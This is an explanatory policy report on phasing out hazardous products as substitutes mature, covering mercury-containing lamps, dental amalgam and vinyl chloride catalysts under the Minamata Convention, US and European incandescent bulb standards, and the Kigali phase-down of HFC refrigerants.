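In November 2023 members set dates for banning the remaining general-purpose fluorescent lamps. Older tubes with halophosphate coatings and most of the remaining compact lamps are banned after 2026, and newer tubes after 2027. CLASP's *Global Leaders Agree to Full Phase-Out of Fluorescent Lighting* estimates that LEDs are on average 40% more efficient than fluorescent lamps. CLASP promotes efficient appliances and campaigned for the ban.

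LEDs explain most of the change between 2013 and 2023. A statement reprinted in US Lighting Trends' *Official COP5 Position of The Clean Lighting Coalition* (2023) says that five years of rapid progress in LEDs made a full phase-out feasible, and that LED retrofits could replace fluorescents in virtually all applications. The coalition wanted the ban, so "virtually all" may be an overstatement, but neither Iran nor the industry prevented the ban for long.

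The 20-month delay over the tubes came from one government's refusal to settle the dates, not from LEDs. The ban's added effect is also unclear. CLASP said in 2022 that LEDs cost half as much to run as fluorescents, so many buyers would have switched anyway. The ban probably hastens the end of a declining product, which is useful but much easier than ending one that people still prefer.

### Dental amalgam

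Dental amalgam, a mixture of mercury and other metals, also went from a partial limit to an end date, but its substitute changed much less. Norway banned amalgam in 2008, five years before governments adopted the treaty, so mercury-free fillings were already good enough for at least one national health system when negotiators chose a phase-down instead of a ban. The phase-down required each member to adopt at least two of nine listed measures, such as training dentists to use alternatives or discouraging insurance that favored amalgam.

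| Conference | Decision on amalgam |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Dentists may not use mercury in bulk; members must disallow or advise against amalgam for baby teeth, children under 15, and pregnant or breastfeeding women, with exceptions for medical need |
| 2023 | Members still using amalgam must report every four years on their progress in reducing it |
| 2025 | Ban on manufacture and trade after 2034, unless a dentist considers amalgam necessary for the patient |

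African governments led the push for a ban. They feared that porous borders and weak laws would make their region a dumping ground for amalgam waste, and they pointed out that small-scale gold miners illegally used mercury meant for dentists. Several rich countries resisted. In 2025 the United Kingdom and Singapore, as well as Iran, worried about what alternatives would cost their public dental programs. India said alternatives were expensive and had poor quality control. One delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the issue for developed countries was "immense administrative work and access to alternatives in rural regions," not science.

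By the end of the week's negotiations, all but two members supported 2030. One wanted no date but eventually gave way. The other insisted on 2034, so the conference adopted that date. The FDI World Dental Federation's *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025) credits lobbying by dentists and dental researchers for the later date and the exception for patients' needs. The federation has reason to exaggerate its influence, but it had asked for roughly what the conference adopted.

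Zero Mercury Working Group (2025) argued that mercury-free fillings are cost-effective, perform as well as amalgam and are in use worldwide. If so, the fillings had been good enough for years, and the change was that more countries had accepted them. Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win* (2025) reports that some 50 countries, including every EU member, had phased out amalgam by the time of the decision. Each national phase-out gave other governments evidence that a phase-out of their own would work, and left fewer governments with a reason to object.

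The ban is also weaker than the 2034 date suggests. The obligation takes effect in March 2027 for members that do not opt out, and it lets dentists decide when amalgam is necessary. A country whose dentists prefer amalgam could keep using a lot of it.

### Who decides when a substitute is feasible?

Most producers of vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC, make it without mercury from ethylene, which usually comes from oil or gas. China makes much of its supply from acetylene, which it can produce from coal, and uses a mercury compound to catalyze the reaction that turns acetylene into vinyl chloride. This is the largest remaining industrial process that uses mercury.

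Negotiators wrote a conditional ban instead of setting a date. Members must stop allowing mercury in vinyl chloride production five years after their conference finds that mercury-free catalysts "based on existing processes" work and are economically feasible. That wording concerns new catalysts for existing processes. On a narrow reading, it excludes the ethylene method, which factories around the world use, because switching to it would require an acetylene producer to replace much of its plant and change its raw material. The ban would then take effect only after something close to a drop-in substitute became available.

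The treaty also does not define "economically feasible" or name an independent body to judge it. The members decide by consensus, because they have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance. A country that uses mercury can therefore block the finding that would require it to stop.

On a Monday evening in 2023, delegates reached an informal consensus that mercury-free alternatives were feasible (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 30 October*, 2023). The next day one member asked to delete the text, and the conference agreed only to collect more information.

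The Minamata Convention's secretariat summarized that information in *Consideration of the feasibility of mercury-free alternatives for manufacturing vinyl chloride monomer* (2025). Switzerland reported that full-scale plants were already using gold and copper catalysts and were economically competitive. The United States said that commercial plants, including some in China, had used gold catalysts. China had tested gold, copper and ruthenium catalysts, with large-scale trials at three companies, and concluded that they were still technically uncertain and too expensive, and that their environmental risks were unknown.

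China had an obvious reason to doubt the catalysts, but it also had the most experience with them. The UN Industrial Development Organization, which ran a project to reduce mercury use in Chinese plants, also reported problems with the gold and copper catalysts in its trials. Campaigners cited the same project as proof that the catalysts were feasible, and Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG Comments to the Minamata Secretariat on Mercury-free Alternative Processes to VCM* (2025) says some perform better than mercury. The catalysts have been shown to work in real factories, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether they are affordable, because the companies that would have to pay for them hold much of the cost data.

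In November 2025 the EU, Norway and the United States proposed declaring the alternatives feasible. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that one upper-middle-income country with 70 affected plants refused to accept the evidence. India had reported only one such plant, so the country was almost certainly China. The country asked instead for a study of how to define feasibility, but other members rejected the request as a dangerous precedent. In the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/5* (2025), members recorded no consensus and agreed to reconsider the question at their next conference, in June 2027. Even if they agree then, the ban will not start until 2032.

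A similar clause led to a quick decision on sodium methylate, a chemical used to make biodiesel. In 2023 members declared mercury-free production feasible after two days of talks, and no government had 70 plants to protect. The contrast suggests that the result of a substitution test depends heavily on who has to be convinced. European law can put the burden of proof on the company that wants to keep using a hazardous chemical, while the mercury treaty lets the user's government withhold consent indefinitely.

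A fixed date avoids this problem, though a country can still miss the date. Mexico has not finished converting its chlor-alkali plants, and the treaty's compliance committee recommended that it do so by 2028, three years after the deadline. But Mexico has to explain the delay to the other members, whereas China can say that the time limit has not started.

### Vaccines and gold mining

The treaty excludes from its bans vaccines that contain thiomersal, a mercury-based preservative, even though a substitute exists. Manufacturers can leave thiomersal out by packing each dose separately, as they do for most childhood vaccines in rich countries. But separate doses cost more and take up more refrigerated space than a ten-dose vial, which is a serious problem for a clinic with one small refrigerator. Studies have found no harm from the tiny amount of mercury in these vaccines, so a ban offered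 little benefit. If it had left fewer children vaccinated, switching to separate doses would have been more dangerous than keeping thiomersal.

In November 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the conference that the United States was eliminating thiomersal from its vaccines and asked other members to reconsider the exclusion. The exclusion remains in the annex that the UN circulated in March 2026.

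Small-scale gold mining is the largest source of mercury emissions, yet the treaty's rule for it is one of the weakest. Miners mix mercury into crushed ore, where it binds to the gold, and then burn the mercury off, often breathing the vapor. Treaty members where such mining is widespread must write a national plan and try to reduce mercury use, but they have no deadline for ending it.

Miners can extract gold without mercury, for example with equipment that separates gold by weight, but poor miners often can't afford the equipment or get a loan to buy it. The international program planetGOLD, which helps small-scale miners give up mercury, was still discussing finance alongside mercury-free processing at a forum in Panama City in September 2026. In terms of the six readiness stages, the substitute works but is not yet affordable for many of the miners who need it.

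Enforcement is another obstacle. High gold prices have attracted organized crime, and many mines are already illegal. A government that can't enforce its mining laws would struggle to enforce a mercury ban even if the equipment were free.

IPEN (2025) wants members to end mercury use in gold mining by 2032 anyway. It argues that allowing the practice suggests that extracting gold without mercury isn't feasible, so governments continue to tolerate it. This is a ban-first argument. A deadline might well persuade governments and lenders to spend more on alternatives, but it would have less effect on miners who already ignore the law. The treaty also requires members to close their mercury mines by 2032, which could make mercury scarcer and more expensive for illegal miners too, although they could still buy recycled or smuggled supplies.

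## Light bulbs: how the public received a mandated substitute

Compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs), which countries are now banning for their mercury, were once the main substitute for another product governments wanted to end, the incandescent bulb. An incandescent bulb heats a wire until it glows and loses up to 90% of its energy as heat. CFLs use about a quarter as much electricity. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) reports that Americans bought about 300 million CFLs in 2012 and that 70% of consumers had at least one at home. Yet Americans bought five times as many incandescents that year. CFLs worked, factories made them in huge numbers, and they cost far less than incandescents over their lifetime, but they had stalled at the last stage of readiness, acceptance by users.

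Incandescent bulbs wasted electricity, which caused some pollution at power plants but mostly cost their owners money. That is a weaker reason for a mandate than the direct health damage from lead or asbestos, because much of the harm falls on the person who chose the bulb. Steven Chu, the US energy secretary, defended the American law as "taking away a choice that continues to let people waste their own money". A Project Syndicate essay quoted Chu and argued that people could choose their own light bulbs, and that governments should improve the new ones instead.

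### What the American law required

President George W. Bush signed the Energy Independence and Security Act in 2007. It set a minimum efficiency that traditional incandescent bulbs could not meet, starting with 100-watt bulbs in January 2012 and ending with 40- and 60-watt bulbs in January 2014.

The law did not force anyone to buy a CFL, because a halogen bulb, which is an improved incandescent, could also meet the limit. The rated-life figures below come from Armitage (2022), *Technology Adoption and the Timing of Environmental Policy*.

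| Bulb | Power needed to match an old 60-watt bulb | Rated life | Life at three hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 60 watts | 1,000 hours | 11 months |
| Halogen | About 43 watts | 2,000 hours | 1.8 years |
| CFL | About 15 watts | 8,000 hours | 7.3 years |
| LED | About 10 watts | 15,000–25,000 hours | 14–23 years |

CFLs had several faults that don't appear in the table. They took time to warm up, many people disliked the color of their light, they cost more to buy, and a broken one could release mercury. Some people said the bulbs caused migraines. Frequent switching also shortened their life in homes, to an average of about 4,560 hours by Armitage's estimate.

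Many Americans chose halogens. By 2015 these made up 40 to 50% of the market for ordinary household bulbs, although they used only about 30% less electricity than traditional incandescents.

### Did buyers know what the old bulbs cost?

Supporters of the law argued that people bought incandescents because they overlooked the cost of running them. Allcott and Taubinsky tested this with two experiments.

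The first was an online experiment with 1,533 people from a nationally representative panel. Each person received $10 to spend on either one CFL or a pack of four incandescents. Both normally sold for about $4, but participants chose between them at 15 pairs of prices. They then read some information and made the 15 choices again. One of each person's 30 choices was real, and the researchers mailed them the bulbs they had chosen.

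The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with CFLs, and took a short quiz to check that they understood. The control group read unrelated facts about bulbs. At normal prices, about 77% of the informed group chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for a CFL by $2.30 on average. Also reading about CFLs' mercury and slow warm-up, as some participants did, made no clear difference.

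So some people had overlooked the savings, but almost a quarter still wanted incandescents after learning that these would cost $40 more.

In the second experiment, in 2011, research assistants surveyed 1,087 shoppers at four large home-improvement stores in Boston, New York and Washington. They showed a random half what each kind of bulb would cost to run. Some shoppers, also chosen at random, received an extra 20% discount on CFLs. The discount raised the share of buyers who chose CFLs by about 10 percentage points. The information had no detectable effect and is unlikely to have raised the share by more than about 6 points. The stores already displayed information about energy use, which may be why more of it didn't help.

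### Why a subsidy did better than a ban

Allcott and Taubinsky used the online results to compare a subsidy for CFLs with a ban on incandescents. They assumed that the information corrected buyers' mistakes and did nothing else. On that assumption, someone who values a CFL $2 more after learning the facts had been undervaluing it by $2.

A $1 subsidy would shift 12.6% of purchases to CFLs. These buyers had valued incandescents about 50 cents more than CFLs, but they had undervalued CFLs by $2.11, so each would gain $1.61 from switching. Averaged over all packages sold, the gain is 20 cents per package.

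A ban also affects people with much stronger preferences. About 4% of purchases came from people who chose incandescents at every price, even when they cost $10 and the CFL was free. Based on what these people said, Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that they valued an incandescent at $15 more than a CFL. These buyers had undervalued CFLs by only $1.77, so forcing them to switch costs each of them about $13.

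| Policy | Change in consumers' welfare per package sold |
|---|---|
| $1 subsidy for CFLs | Gain of 20 cents |
| $3 subsidy, the best of those tested | Gain of 26 cents |
| $10 subsidy | Gain of 13 cents |
| Ban on incandescents | Loss of 44 cents |

Nearly all the damage from the ban therefore comes from a small group. The $15 figure is partly a guess, but assuming $12 still gives a loss of 34 cents.

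A more serious weakness is that the calculation leaves out environmental harm. Allcott and Taubinsky argue that American electricity prices include so many fixed costs that they may already exceed the full social cost of using a little more power. But they calculate that an uncounted harm of more than $3.60 per package would make the ban worthwhile. A CFL that lasts its rated life saves about 360 kilowatt-hours. At half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average at the time, climate damage of $20 a tonne would reach that threshold. If the bulb lasts only 4,560 hours, the threshold is about $35 a tonne. The Project Syndicate essay put the damage at $7 a tonne, while EPA's 2023 estimate was about $190. Anyone who accepts EPA's figure could reasonably favor the ban.

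The experiment also did not include halogens. Under the real law, people who hated CFLs could buy halogens, which gave much the same light as the old bulbs, so the law probably harmed them far less than the ban in the model.

### An environmental label that put off some buyers

How governments promote a substitute may also affect whether people accept it. *Political Ideology Affects Energy-Efficiency Attitudes and Choices* (Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick, 2013) reports a survey and an experiment. In the survey, conservative Americans were less supportive of investing in energy efficiency than liberals. In the experiment, people chose between an incandescent bulb and a CFL, and for some of them the CFL carried a label about protecting the environment.

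When the compact fluorescent bulb (CFL) cost more and had no label, most people chose it, whatever their politics. Adding the label made moderates and conservatives less likely to buy it. Scientific American's *Political ideology can dominate other factors in choosing energy efficiency* adds that liberals chose the CFL at either price, and that everyone chose it when both bulbs cost the same, with or without the label.

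A law that politicians defend on environmental grounds may put people off in the same way, although the experiment didn't test that. The experiment's result at equal prices is more encouraging for regulators, because it suggests that political objections to a substitute matter less once it costs no more than the old product. National Geographic noted that the experiment did not include LEDs.

### Repeal attempts in Congress and delay in Europe

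Opposition to the American law grew as the first deadline approached. In July 2011 a majority of the House voted to repeal it, but the bill failed because the procedure used required a two-thirds majority. In December Congress barred the Department of Energy from spending money to enforce the limits, and renewed the restriction in later years.

The restriction had little effect. Armitage calls the 2011 vote "a largely symbolic gesture" because the major manufacturers all obeyed the limits anyway. They had known about the deadlines for four years and had probably already prepared their factories.

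The European Union began a six-year phase-out of incandescent bulbs in 2009. Newspapers reported that some Germans were hoarding 100-watt bulbs before the first stage took effect that September. This is good evidence that some people strongly preferred the old bulbs, but we can't infer much about how many did, because a few people buying in bulk can empty a shelf.

The last European stage was due to remove most halogens in September 2016. Some manufacturers and governments wanted to delay or drop it, and the governments cited consumers' concerns. A 2013 review for the European Commission had forecast how soon LEDs would be good enough. According to CLASP's *Real-time, Evidence-based Policy-making*, LEDs on sale by 2014 already performed as well as the review had expected for 2018 to 2020. CLASP wanted strict limits, but anyone could check its claim against the bulbs on sale. The EU still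 postponed the stage to 2018. The review's forecast was wrong within a year, even though the reviewers, unlike DuPont with its CFC substitutes, had no obvious motive to make LEDs look further off than they were.

### Did the early substitutes hold back LEDs?

LEDs turn electricity directly into light, without heating a wire. They entered the American household market in the early 2010s, particularly after Philips introduced a new replacement for the 60-watt bulb in early 2012, just as the 2007 law took effect. LEDs gradually became better than CFLs in almost every way, and the median price of an LED bulb fell by about $3.25 a year.

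Someone who put a CFL in a lamp in 2012 might not need another bulb for four to seven years. The people who bought CFLs early were also the ones most likely to want LEDs. Encouraging CFLs could therefore take the best customers for LEDs out of the market just as LEDs arrived.

Armitage measured this effect with sales records from stores in 852 American counties between 2010 and 2018. Armitage's model estimates which bulbs different households prefer and predicts from each bulb's lifetime when they will need another. Armitage then simulated sales with different dates for the efficiency standards and different end dates for a $1 rebate on every CFL.

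| Choice | Effect on LED sales, 2010–18 | Date with the least environmental harm per hour of light |
|---|---|---|
| Start standards in 2012 instead of 2018 | 35.6% lower | 2012 |
| End CFL rebates after 2012 instead of 2018 | 20.4% higher | After 2014 |

Early standards reduced LED sales considerably, mostly because halogens last longer than the old bulbs, so people needed fewer new ones. Early standards were still slightly better for the environment because they saved electricity immediately. Starting them in 2012 instead of 2018 cut the average environmental harm per hour of light by 2.5%. Rebates helped more when they started early and stopped in time. Many American programs ran too long by this measure. In 2015, 80 of the 101 programs offering rebates on ordinary household bulbs still covered CFLs.

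An early substitute does the most damage if it lasts a long time and saves little, and if something much better is about to arrive. Suppose someone uses a lamp for three hours a day, and a good LED will arrive in two years. Over seven years, the lamp would use about 150 kilowatt-hours with a halogen until the LED arrives, and about 185 with incandescents until then, so switching early is better. But if the halogen lasted all seven years and the owner kept it until it failed, the lamp would use about 330. Armitage's simulations show the same pattern, with late standards better for the environment if halogens lasted as long as CFLs.

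The simulations assume that LEDs would have arrived at the same time, and become cheaper at the same rate, whatever the law required. If weaker early sales slowed the fall in LED prices, acting early did more harm than Armitage's figures suggest. The assumption is reasonable for this period, because much of the progress came from outside the lighting market. Physicists invented the blue LED in the early 1990s, companies improved LEDs for screens, and China subsidized LED factories. The ban-first account therefore explains little about the invention of LEDs. It explains slightly more about household LED bulbs, because the 2007 law also created the prize that Philips won with its 2012 bulb.

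### Reversals in Washington

The 2007 law scheduled a stricter limit for January 2020, when bulbs would have to produce at least 45 lumens (the unit of light output) per watt. Halogens cannot meet that limit, so only CFLs and LEDs would remain.

In 2019 the Trump administration canceled the change. President Trump said that "what's saved is not worth it" and mentioned price, according to the Associated Press' *Administration switches off rule for thriftier light bulbs*. Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards* reported that the manufacturers' association NEMA said the decision would make little difference because LEDs already made up about 70% of ordinary bulbs. That may be too high, since Armitage puts the share at about 35% in 2018. NRDC, which opposed the decision, pointed out in *Trump Administration Defies 2007 Law & Ties Americans to Energy-Wasting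 Bulbs* that incandescents were still almost half of all sales across all shapes, including candle-shaped bulbs and floodlights.

The Biden administration restored the limit in 2022, and from August 2023 stores could no longer sell bulbs that failed it. In 2024 the Department of Energy adopted a minimum of more than 120 lumens per watt, which will remove CFLs as well. It applies to bulbs made or imported from July 25, 2028, according to the department's *DOE Finalizes Efficiency Standards for Lightbulbs to Save Americans Billions*.

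Republicans are still trying to undo these rules. In 2025 Senator Mike Lee introduced the Liberating Incandescent Technology Act, which would end federal efficiency limits on ordinary bulbs, according to a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee summary. In July 2026 the second Trump administration proposed new procedures that would make future standards harder to justify. But the proposal would not change any existing bulb standard (Inside Lighting 2026, *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards*). In August Lee introduced a broader bill on appliance standards (Portuondo 2026, *Lee introduces bill to rewrite energy efficiency rules*). That bill, which the Senate was considering in September, could also lead to the repeal of old standards (Dalban 2026, *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards*).

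Manufacturers want future standards to be more predictable but don't want the new procedures to "apply retroactively to standards already finalized", according to *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (Walton, 2026). American refiners took a similar position in the 1980s, when they defended limits on lead after paying for the equipment to meet them.

### Did a poor substitute endanger the ban?

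In 2011, when CFLs were the main efficient bulb and their faults were familiar, a majority of the House voted for repeal. That vote is the best evidence that the quality of the available substitute affected opposition to the mandate. Opponents might have found it harder to win those votes if good LEDs had already been on sale.

But the faults of CFLs cannot explain all of the hostility. The 2019 reversal came when LEDs were cheap and popular, and Lee's bills came even later. Some of the remaining opponents object to the government choosing people's light bulbs at all, and a better bulb won't resolve that objection. Ben Lieberman, a critic of the rules quoted in California Insider's *Trump Sought to Reverse Ban on Incandescent Light Bulbs*, says that people who prefer incandescent light should be free to buy it "whether they are right or wrong about it".

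The law was still in force when LEDs removed most of the practical objections. Halogens probably helped it last, because they gave people who disliked CFLs something else to buy. The stricter limit took effect only in 2023, when shoppers could buy LEDs that lit up at once, contained no mercury and came in warm colors. On this evidence, the stepwise account fits the American phase-out best, because an easy limit came first and a harder one followed after the substitute had improved.

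Congress set the 45-lumen-per-watt minimum in 2007, years before good household LEDs were on sale, and could not have known they would arrive by 2020. CFLs were then the only common household bulbs that could meet the minimum. If LEDs had arrived ten years later, the law would have left Americans with only CFLs in 2020, including people who had refused a free one.

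## HFCs and HFOs: replacing the first replacements

HFC-134a, the refrigerant that DuPont raced to sell after 1988, let carmakers and refrigerator makers replace CFC-12 with a chemical that does almost no harm to the ozone layer. But it is a greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase it down along with the rest of its chemical family, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

In air samples, CFC-12 peaked at about 540 parts per trillion in the early 2000s and had fallen below 500 by 2020. HFC-134a rose from almost nothing in 1990 to more than 100 parts per trillion by 2020. By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a review by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol. This growth came mainly from the replacement of older chemicals and the spread of air conditioning.

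### Three refrigerants for the same job

Global warming potential (GWP) is the warming that a kilogram of a gas causes over a set period, usually 100 years, divided by the warming from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. It depends on how strongly the gas absorbs heat and how long it stays in the air. Carmakers have used three refrigerants in turn, and the latest is a hydrofluoroolefin (HFO). HFOs are related to HFCs but have a double bond that makes them break down quickly.

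| | CFC-12 | HFC-134a | HFO-1234yf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone damage (CFC-11 = 1) | 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| GWP over 100 years | 10,900 | 1,430 | Less than 1 |
| Time in the air | About 100 years | About 14 years | Less than two weeks |
| Flammability | None | None in normal use | Mild |
| Price | $1.30–1.75 a kilogram in 1987 | Forecast in 1987 at 3–5 times the price of CFCs | Roughly ten times HFC-134a when carmakers began using it |

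Andersen and colleagues report that the 1987 figures come from a team of experts that EPA assembled. A modern car holds only about half a kilogram of refrigerant, so even a tenfold price difference adds little to the car's cost.

A kilogram of refrigerant leaked from a car causes as much warming as 10.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it is CFC-12, 1.4 tonnes if it is HFC-134a, and less than a kilogram if it is HFO-1234yf. The switch from CFC-12 to HFC-134a brings a smaller reduction when measured over 20 years, because HFC-134a does most of its warming in its first decades. Its 20-year GWP is about 3,800, roughly a third of CFC-12's, compared with an eighth in the figures above.

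### Why industry chose HFCs despite the warnings

Scientists published the warming effect of HFCs before DuPont's first HFC refrigerants reached the market. In April 1990, Donald Fisher of DuPont and colleagues published calculations in *Nature* of how much the CFC replacements would warm the climate. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), released the same year, gave HFC-134a a GWP of 1,200, close to the modern figure.

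Governments and companies accepted HFC-134a because they were comparing it with CFC-12, which was worse for both the ozone layer and the climate. HFC-134a also didn't burn, and producers had organized years of toxicity tests on it. No treaty limited greenhouse gases in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did cover HFCs, but countries could meet their targets by cutting other gases.

Producers also had a large investment to protect. In 2002 Barbara Minor, a DuPont engineer who had helped the company file 20 HFC patents by the end of 1989, told ACHR News that DuPont had studied most possible refrigerant molecules. "I'm confident that we've developed the best products," she said. The article marked DuPont's 200th anniversary, so we should expect some pride, and DuPont also said the search wasn't over. But five years later, DuPont and its rival Honeywell were jointly promoting HFO-1234yf.

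HFCs are therefore an unusual example of regrettable substitution, because their main harm was known when companies adopted them. The mistake was to adopt them without an end date like the one governments set for most HCFCs in 1992.

### The European limit on car refrigerants

The European Union set a limit for cars before carmakers had agreed on a refrigerant that met it. A 2006 directive banned refrigerants with a GWP above 150 in the air conditioners of new car models starting in January 2011, and of all new cars starting in January 2017.

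Two known refrigerants could meet the limit. Carbon dioxide has a GWP of 1 by definition, but it needs a system built for much higher pressure. HFC-152a has a GWP of about 124, but it is flammable. Engineers had made both work in test cars, but no carmaker had committed to mass production.

In 2007 Honeywell and DuPont presented HFO-1234yf, which works in nearly the same equipment as HFC-134a. German carmakers had announced they would use carbon dioxide, but changed their minds in 2010 because the rest of the industry preferred the new chemical. When the producers couldn't supply enough of it, the European Commission let carmakers keep using HFC-134a in new models until the end of 2012.

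This is one of the better examples of the ban-first account. A limit created the demand, and a substitute that nobody had been selling appeared within a few years. But the companies had longer than that to prepare, because the Commission had proposed restrictions in 2003. They also had decades of experience with similar molecules.

### Daimler's fire tests

In September 2012 the German carmaker Daimler announced that HFO-1234yf had caught fire in its tests. Its engineers had simulated a head-on collision in which the refrigerant, mixed with compressor oil, sprayed onto hot engine parts. Burning HFO-1234yf releases hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic. Daimler refused to use the chemical and kept filling new cars with HFC-134a.

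A project organized by SAE International, a society of automotive engineers, estimated in 2013 that HFO-1234yf would cause about three fires in every trillion hours of driving. Cars catch fire from all causes about once in a million hours, some 300,000 times as often. SAE's experts also considered Daimler's test unrealistic. The project included companies that wanted to use the refrigerant, and Daimler, BMW and Audi had withdrawn from it.

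Germany's motor transport authority ran its own crash tests on several models. It found no danger serious enough to require action under product safety law. However, one car caught fire in an additional test under harsher conditions, and the authority recommended more research. The Commission's scientists reviewed these results in 2014 and found no evidence of a serious risk.

Daimler had shown that such a fire could happen, but there is stronger evidence that it would be extremely rare. Carmakers have since put HFO-1234yf into tens of millions of cars. By the 2021 model year, well over 90% of new American cars used it.

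The dispute let Daimler sell cars with a refrigerant whose global warming potential was about ten times the limit. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany had broken the law by failing to act on 133,713 of them. Daimler eventually fitted carbon dioxide systems in some expensive models and used HFO-1234yf with extra fire protection in others. The objection to HFO-1234yf therefore encouraged the use of carbon dioxide, but it also prolonged the use of the refrigerant that the directive was meant to phase out.

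### The Kigali Amendment

Andersen and colleagues trace the global agreement on HFCs to a 2009 article by the atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and his team, who projected that by 2050 uncontrolled HFC emissions could have 9–19% of the warming effect of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. After seven years of talks, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs. The Protocol exists to protect the ozone layer, which HFCs barely affect, but its members already had a system for controlling the production of refrigerants and paying poor countries to replace them.

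Each country's limit is a percentage of its baseline. According to the fluorocarbon industry's summary *Kigali Amendment*, the baseline is the country's average HFC consumption in certain years plus part of its earlier HCFC allowance. The HCFC part leaves room for countries that had not yet finished replacing HCFCs.

| Countries | Baseline | First limits | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | HFCs in 2011–13, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | 10% cut in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029 | 85% by 2036 |
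| Russia and four neighbors | HFCs in 2011–13, plus 25% | 5% cut in 2020, 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | HFCs in 2020–22, plus 65% | Freeze in 2024, 10% cut in 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | HFCs in 2024–26, plus 65% | Freeze in 2028, 10% cut in 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the hot countries received later dates because some alternatives work less well in high temperatures and negotiators expected better ones to take time. Similarly, the amendment phases HFCs down rather than out because substitutes existed for many uses in 2016, but not for all. Ten years later, two of the difficult uses are asthma inhalers, where HFC-134a had itself replaced CFCs, and some aircraft fire extinguishers.

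The limits apply to total GWP, not to weight. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of HFC-134a, equivalent to 143,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. After a 40% cut, it may use the equivalent of 85,800 tonnes. If it can switch to HFC-32, which has a GWP of 675, it may use 127 tonnes of refrigerant, more than before. This flexibility makes the early cuts much easier, but to reach an 85% cut the country must also use less refrigerant or switch to chemicals with a very low GWP.

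### Who gained from limiting HFCs

By then, many Chinese factories made HFC-134a, and it was cheap. Honeywell and DuPont held the main patents on using HFO-1234yf in cars, and both supported the phase-down. Their position resembled DuPont's on CFCs in 1988, except that the replacement was already on sale. Indian officials objected that developing countries would have to buy expensive patented chemicals.

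The same division appeared in an American court. In 2015 EPA used the law under which it reviews CFC replacements to ban HFC-134a in new cars from the 2021 model year and to restrict other HFCs. Two HFC producers, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued. Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants, defended the order. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA couldn't use this law to make a company replace a chemical that didn't damage ozone, even if the company had adopted it as a substitute for one that did.

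In December 2020, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which requires an 85% phase-down of HFCs by 2036. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) explains that the bill won unusual support from both parties because makers of alternative refrigerants were scattered across the country. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Having a ready substitute helped, because it meant senators had local companies that would profit from the limit. The amendment also provides for a ban on HFC trade with non-members from 2033, so staying out could have shut those companies out of export markets.

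The substitute-first account therefore fits Kigali much better than it fits the original Montreal Protocol. But Europe's 2006 limit had helped create HFO-1234yf, so the longer history is closer to the stepwise account.

### What monitoring has found since Kigali

By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries, both began to fall in 2023, a year before the freeze.

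The fall may be partly a return to normal. Most developing countries' baselines depend on their consumption in 2020–22, and China based its companies' quotas on their output in those years, so companies had a reason to produce more until the end of 2022 and less afterward. The next few years of data should help to show how much of the fall comes from new technology.

Reported figures can also omit emissions. HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, has a GWP of 14,800. China and India had reported destroying most of their HFC-23, which should have reduced world emissions to about 2,400 tonnes a year. Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in 2020 that atmospheric measurements implied emissions of 15,900 tonnes in 2018. The gap was still on the agenda when the Protocol's members met in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily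 but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. They also agreed on a $695 million budget for 2027–29 to help developing countries.

The phase-down created a black market in Europe. HFC prices rose steeply after the EU cut its quotas in 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which had found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, estimated that smuggled HFCs equaled about 16% of the legal quota that year.

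### American delays and European deadlines

The AIM Act lets EPA restrict HFCs in particular kinds of equipment, but EPA must consider, among other factors, whether substitutes are achievable, safe and affordable. In 2023, under President Biden, EPA set limits for more than 40 kinds of use. In May 2026, under President Trump, it weighed the same factors and loosened several of those limits, as EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) explains.

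| Equipment | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| New supermarket systems | GWP limit of 150 or 300 from 2027 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| New cold-storage warehouses | 150 or 300 from 2026 | 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 with a GWP above 700 | Installers had to finish by 2026 | Installers may use up the stock |
| Small cooling systems for making computer chips | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 |

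EPA expects the changes to save $976 million by 2050. That figure counts savings for equipment owners but not the cost to manufacturers that had already invested in new equipment, the effect on HFC prices or the harm from any extra emissions. The extra emissions may be smaller than those in the table, because the AIM Act's overall cap on HFCs still applies. If supermarkets use more of a shrinking supply, other users will have less and will probably pay more.

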